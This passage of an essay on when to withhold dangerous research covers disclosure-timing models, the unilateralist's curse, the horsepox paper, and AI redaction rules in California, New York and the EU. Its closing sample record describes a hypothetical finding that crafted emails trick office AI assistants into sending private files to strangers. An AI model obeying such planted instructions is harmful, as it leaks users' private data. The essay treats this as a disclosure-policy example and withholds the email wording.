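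Against fast adversaries, almost all the benefit of withholding comes in the first three months, and helping defenders move faster does more than extending the window. If patching times follow the model's pattern, a median of 43 days corresponds to m ≈ 5.9, and the earlier median of 32 days to m ≈ 7.9. With s = 6 and a six-month window, defenders would succeed 49 per cent of the time at the slower pace and 57 per cent at the faster one. This is a rough illustration, because those medians describe ordinary organisations installing finished patches and may exclude flaws that nobody fixed.

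Withholding has poor prospects when a defence takes years, as a vaccine might. Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. Withholding for one year then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and even permanent secrecy would succeed no more than 11.1 per cent of the time.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula treats the defenders as a single group and leaves out the possibility that one of them leaks the details or that the defence fails. If one defence in six failed, 74 per cent would fall to about 62. The formula also gives only the chance that a defence comes first, not how many people it covers or how much harm it prevents.

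### What withholding costs

Policymakers lose evidence when researchers withhold results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI and biological or chemical weapons. The most direct evidence would come from comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Running such a study or publishing its results could spread dangerous information or break laws and treaties, so researchers often test harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially data about how states use AI.

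Developers publish some of their own tests in varying detail and withhold others entirely. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether such tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. Policymakers who rely on them could therefore adopt rules so strict that they obstruct useful medical research for little reason, or so weak that they leave people exposed.

Withholding causes only part of this gap, because the studies are also expensive and few have been run. Some of the withheld results could probably reach policymakers privately, as the mirror bacteria group's briefings did. But independent scientists can't challenge a result shared only in a private briefing, and a legislator who has to defend a rule in public can't cite it.

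Errors in the withheld part also go uncorrected for longer, as they did with the botulinum toxin. Suppose each specialist who sees the details has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a mistake within a year. Ten approved readers would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding it, and 200 readers about a 98 per cent chance. The 2 per cent is invented, but in any managed access scheme, every added reader makes both a correction and a leak more likely.

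Visible omissions can make the public less willing to believe what is released. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Classified or Coverup?* with documents about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but a conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile. Some of the roughly 2,500 participants read three documents supporting the official account. Others read the same words with black boxes added over blank space, so that something appeared to be missing. A control group read recipes.

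On a scale from 1 to 6, average belief in the conspiracy was 2.60 among those who read recipes, 2.32 among those who read the clean documents, and 2.52 among those who read the documents with black boxes. The clean documents clearly reduced belief. The documents with boxes did not reliably reduce it, although they contained all the same evidence. A second experiment also found more belief among people who saw the boxes. People inclined to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly than others, and the lack of a stated reason for the redactions did not seem to explain the effect.

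The difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and involved government papers about a plane crash rather than scientific articles. A sentence saying that a paper omits a method may look less suspicious than a page of blacked-out text. But disclosing an omission may still make readers suspicious, so it helps to keep omissions few and to make the published evidence strong enough to persuade readers by itself.

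### When the harm cannot be undone

A defender of withholding can accept all these drawbacks and still argue for a delay, because publication can't be undone and a withheld method can still be published next year. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, even a slightly smaller chance of it may matter a great deal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month delay makes a catastrophe that would kill a million people less likely by one in 10,000. The delay saves 100 lives on average, so withholding is the better choice even if 20 people die because a treatment is held up. But if the delay reduces the chance by only one in a million, it saves one life on average, and the author should publish. An author who makes this argument therefore has to estimate both how bad the catastrophe would be and how much withholding reduces its probability.

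Commey's model includes a term for irreversible losses. If that term is large enough, restricting access is better than open release, however quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. But if the only people able to cause a catastrophe already have the method, hiding it from defenders does not prevent one.

Secrecy can also cause irreversible losses. People may die of a disease while vaccine developers wait for details, and the theft of a secret file can't be undone. Commey varied the penalty assigned to such losses under restricted access. Restricted access was the best policy in about 26 per cent of cases when the penalty was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in about 13 per cent when it was in the highest.

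Publication cannot be undone, which is a good reason to wait when an author expects to learn something or a defence is on the way. It is a much weaker reason to withhold something indefinitely with no plan to review the decision.

### What nobody has measured

Commey's values for s, d and m are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. The model compares four policies, from restricted access to almost unrestricted release, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Restricted access came out best in 18 per cent of them. That share was 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and 32 per cent with a wider one. These percentages are not probabilities that restriction is right.

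Commey lists quantities that a real decision would need but that nobody has measured. They include how long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain a substitute, how long defenders take to obtain one legally and at what cost, and how long it takes to put a working defence in place after receiving access. The list also covers the harm that opportunists would do only if the information were public, the extra protection that wide participation produces, and how often restrictions block legitimate defensive work. For a finding under managed access, that last measure would include how often a committee refuses or delays a genuine applicant.

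Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best freely downloadable AI models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey points out that this is a gap between release dates. It does not show when a particular adversary or hospital could use a model.

One reconstruction is also very weak evidence about how long reconstruction takes on average. If Schrottenloher's two months were one random draw from Commey's model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average wait would run from about two weeks to more than six years. A test of reconstruction uplift could narrow that range for people like the testers, but the author would still have to guess how similar adversaries are to them.

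An author can use the model without knowing the exact rates. With no end date, defenders are more likely than not to finish first only when m is greater than s, so the author mainly has to judge which side is faster. A fixed publication date makes success less likely, and if the window is shorter than defenders usually need, they will probably fail even without any adversaries.

Few researchers publish even a rough comparison of this kind. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that 44 per cent stated both harms and benefits, but only 7 per cent, or about four papers, documented how the researchers had weighed them and what they decided.

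## Who decides, and what they must put on record

An author can only estimate the benefits and risks of a release, and that estimate may be biased towards publishing. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, told the National Academies that enthusiasm can lead researchers to exaggerate the benefits of their work. Researchers may also discount the risks because they know little about possible adversaries. A colleague with no stake in the paper can help correct this. But even a group of unbiased people will often release something harmful if any one member can release it without the others' agreement.

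### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five researchers know a dangerous method, and each will publish it if they think that would do more good than harm. On some scale, publication has a true value of −1, so it would be a mistake. The researchers estimate its value at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.8 and +0.2. Their average is right, and four would keep the method private, but the fifth publishes it and the others cannot take it back.

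This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The most optimistic person determines the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic, even though nobody in the example is selfish or careless.

In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each researcher has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a release worth −1. The chance that at least one of N researchers does so is

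1 − (1 − 0.159)^N.

The table compares this with the chance that a majority makes the same mistake.

| People who know the method | Mistaken release if anyone can publish | Mistaken release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

In practice, people's errors are not fully independent. Biologists who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the unilateralist's curse but also makes a vote less useful.

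An author may also undercount the people who could publish. The count should include anyone who could reconstruct the withheld part. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was shutting the public out of the debate. Similarly, Google's team withheld its quantum circuits, but Schrottenloher could still publish his own.

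Researchers who cannot consult each other can compensate by requiring a higher estimated value before they publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case where the true values of possible releases are also spread around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could publish, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to about 1. To use this rule, an author needs to know roughly how many others have the same information.

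The curse also leads to too few releases when any one person can block them. If publication is worth +1 and each of five committee members has a veto, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. A committee that decides by majority avoids both problems. A wrongful block does less lasting damage than a wrongful release if the committee has to reconsider the block later, so it might reasonably require more than a bare majority to publish the most dangerous details.

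Holding a vote creates its own risk, because the voters need to know something about the secret. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute. An author can reduce this problem by first asking for advice on a general description, then showing the full method only to the few people who have to decide.

The main objection to deferring to a group is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissent may simply be more memorable, and that past societies may have been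 so deferential that the curse helped them.

Partial disclosure weakens the objection. A dissenter usually wants to reveal a danger or someone's bad behavior, and rarely needs to publish a working method to do so. A research group could therefore let any member disclose the danger and require agreement only to publish the method.

### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper on making horsepox virus in the laboratory. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The team worked with a company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics argued that the world already had smallpox vaccines and that the paper could help someone recreate smallpox.

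Two journals turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. One of them, *Science*, told the authors that the new knowledge did not justify the administrative work of handling a paper that might be misused. A committee at *PLOS ONE* decided that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse. Authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so the journal most willing to publish makes the decision.

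If publication was worth −1, the chance of a mistaken acceptance was 16 per cent with one journal and 40 per cent with three judging independently. Nobody knows the true value, and *PLOS ONE* may have been right to publish. The model also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, whereas the company had a financial interest in the vaccine. The case shows how the unilateralist's curse could affect publication without proving that anyone made a mistake.

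By then, the journals could do little to keep the general finding secret. The team had told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee about the work in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017. Esvelt pointed out that specialists already knew the work was feasible. The journals mainly had to decide what to do about the method. A journal could in principle have published the evidence about the vaccine and put the method under managed access, but somebody would have had to run the scheme, and other journals would have had to refuse the full version.

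### What journals do

Bostrom and colleagues thought the screening that a group of journals introduced in the early 2000s might have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse. It could do so only if most journals took part and judged papers in a similar way. According to the National Academies, editors at *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and did not reject any of them on grounds of risk.

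In September 2025, WHO brought together editors, major journal publishers and a preprint publisher, which posts papers online before peer review. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the meeting. Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also use to do harm. Journals' existing practices included asking authors to declare possible misuse, sending papers to experts, and referring difficult cases upwards. The participants discussed differing definitions of dual-use research, low awareness among researchers, and the weaknesses that alternative publication routes create. They wanted journals to assess papers more consistently, recruit more expertise in new fields, and handle sensitive data and code better.

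If journals assessed papers more consistently, authors would gain less by trying another journal, which would address part of the horsepox problem. It would help even more if a journal that refused a paper on security grounds could confidentially tell the next journal. Neither change would stop an author from posting the paper on a personal website.

Editors also see a paper very late. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers were trained to recognize risky research, and that it was unfair to ask them to. He wanted funding agencies to identify worrying projects at the start and plan how to handle them. This would bring in a second opinion before there were any results to leak. But an agency cannot foresee every result, and private companies often don't need its money.

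WHO describes governing dual-use research as a responsibility shared by governments, scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and others. That is a sensible general principle, but each paper still needs one body with the authority to decide what to withhold.

### Redaction rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has the most explicit rule on redaction among the main AI laws. It applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

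According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of the redaction, justify it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years.

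That qualification is reasonable, because a detailed reason for hiding something can reveal what it is. It also lets the developer decide how much to explain. The redaction rule does not require the developer to show anyone the full text. Developers send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the office does not face the problem a US agency would have had if it held the bird flu details.

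Developers must explain their redactions, but the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer can therefore leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything, and so without having to mark or justify the omission.

New York initially went further. The version of its RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to give two state bodies access to unredacted safety protocols and to pay for an annual outside audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A later law repeals and replaces that version, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January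 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law does not require an outside audit.

New York's redaction rules now closely follow California's. The law firm Davis Polk lists the same permitted grounds, duty to describe and justify each redaction, and five-year storage requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers must give the description and reason only where possible.

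The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives a regulator more access. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and may not redact these documents unless a national security law requires it. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

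| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Protecting safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| What the public learns about the cuts | Their character and justification, as far as is safe | No separate explanation of each cut |
| What officials receive | Summaries of some risk assessments | The full framework and model report |
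| How long the developer keeps the full record | Five years | Ten years after the model's release |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of safety rules. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports that Anthropic publishes with redactions. In some circumstances it also requires an outside reviewer to read a full or nearly full version and comment publicly. Neither the Californian law nor the European code provides for such public comment on the redacted passages. But Anthropic can rewrite its policy. California's five-year storage rule applies to Anthropic only when it publishes a document to comply with that law.

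### Navaie's proposal

None of these rules requires a named person to take responsibility for withholding a particular detail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure that would. It begins with four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the researcher releases |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law permits, the tests and overall results |
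| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, attack details or the model's weights |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only |
| L3, delayed release | The finding's existence and the reason for the delay now, and the rest when the risk falls or a defence exists |

L2 determines who receives the material and L3 determines when, so the levels do not form a single scale and an author may need both. Microsoft's protein data, for instance, is under managed access, and its custodian may release it when the risk subsides. No level provides for permanent secrecy, so an author could withhold a dangerous sequence indefinitely only if a committee renewed the decision at each review date.

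The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert. For each restriction they complete and sign a record with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible that is, and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether redaction, combining the data or managed access would reduce the risk.
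4. The level of disclosure they have chosen.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering it.

If any part of the record is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. This requires the person who wants to withhold information to justify doing so, which is a good rule for ordinary research. But it could be dangerous if a researcher cannot yet estimate the harm from a new microbe, because publication cannot be undone. A short restriction would give the researcher time to complete the record.

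The public sees a log with the level, the review date, the categories of withheld material and the names of those who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction after its review date. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then considers the challenge.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues earlier suggested, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, that AI laboratories set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. Such a board can act quickly and already knows the withheld details, but its members work for the company whose interests are at stake. Navaie also lets an internal safety team replace the outside expert when the subject is proprietary. He requires a named outsider only for more serious claims, such as that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For a claim that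 a company uses to justify releasing a model, Navaie requires a standing committee with recorded minutes.

Naming the members makes them accountable, but it also lets a thief or a foreign government learn who knows the secret. Gidney had the same worry about people who publish zero-knowledge proofs. For the most dangerous findings, an institution could publish only the outside members' names and file the others with a regulator.

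Nobody has yet tested this procedure on real decisions. Navaie's trial covered a scoring system for the wider code of research practice. One person scored most of eight influential AI papers, and a second person scored three of them. They agreed on 83 per cent of the 24 scores they both gave. This shows that two people can apply the system similarly, but the trial did not test whether a committee would withhold the right material. Navaie describes the whole code as a proposal that still needs validation.

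### Could "information hazard" hide something else?

A company could call a result an information hazard when its real aim is to protect a product or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily check, because they would have to read the withheld part. The US executive order on classification addresses a similar risk by forbidding officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, restrain competition or conceal lawbreaking.

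California handles commercial secrecy quite well. A developer can openly give protecting a trade secret as its reason for withholding information, so it has less reason to invent a threat. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). However, a false reason may go unnoticed unless an employee complains or an investigator asks for the stored original, which the developer can delete after five years.

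The European code offers a stronger check because officials can compare the full report with the public one. Readers still have to trust those officials to look and to object. Under Anthropic's policy, readers can get a public opinion from someone outside the company, as they did when METR judged the reasons for individual redactions, but this still requires the company's cooperation.

Journals have an advantage here because referees usually see much more of the method than the public does and have no product to protect. Referees may be the author's rivals, but they can still object that an omission makes the paper look better than it is.

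Navaie's record would make a false excuse harder to sustain, because a researcher would have to describe a plausible attacker and persuade an outsider to sign the description. But the proposal is awkward for legitimate commercial secrets. Navaie uses the same four levels for them as for dangerous information, while the committee's form covers only misuse. A company with an ordinary trade secret could not honestly fill in the first part, and might be tempted to invent an attacker.

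A better form would record commercial and legal reasons separately. The committee could also ask whether the author would have withheld the same kind of detail if the result had been favourable. If a company normally publishes its test scores but withholds this year's poor scores as hazardous, the committee should ask for a strong explanation.

### A sample record

Suppose a university team finds that certain emails can trick office AI assistants into sending private files to strangers. It recommends that assistants ask for confirmation before sending any file outside the organisation. The team's record might look like this.

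| Item | Entry | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Released part | The type of assistant, a rounded success rate and the recommendation | Everything |
| Withheld part | The wording of the emails and the program that writes them | These two categories |
| Possible misuse | Fraudsters with little skill could copy the emails and steal files from many small firms | A one-sentence summary |
| Likelihood and harm | Likely within weeks of publication, with modest losses at each of several thousand firms | A one-sentence summary |
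| Ways to reduce the risk | Removing the wording is not enough, because the program can produce more. The three makers and vetted testers can use the full version safely | Everything |
| Level | L2, controlled access | Everything |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or when all three makers have fixed the flaw, if that is sooner | Everything |
| Decision | Two votes to one, by the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from another department and a security specialist from another university. The specialist voted against because she expected all three makers to fix the flaw within a month | The names and the vote |
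| Other reasons for withholding | One maker asked the team to omit its name, for commercial reasons | Everything except the maker's name |
| Full version | Stored by the university for ten years | Its hash |

The vote, the dissenter's reason, the separate line for commercial reasons and the storage period are additions to Navaie's form. The hash comes from another part of the proposal, where Navaie asks authors to publish hashes of their main files.

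The security specialist would have preferred to publish everything after that month. If the makers still have not fixed the flaw by June, the committee can see from the record that her forecast was wrong and ask the makers why.
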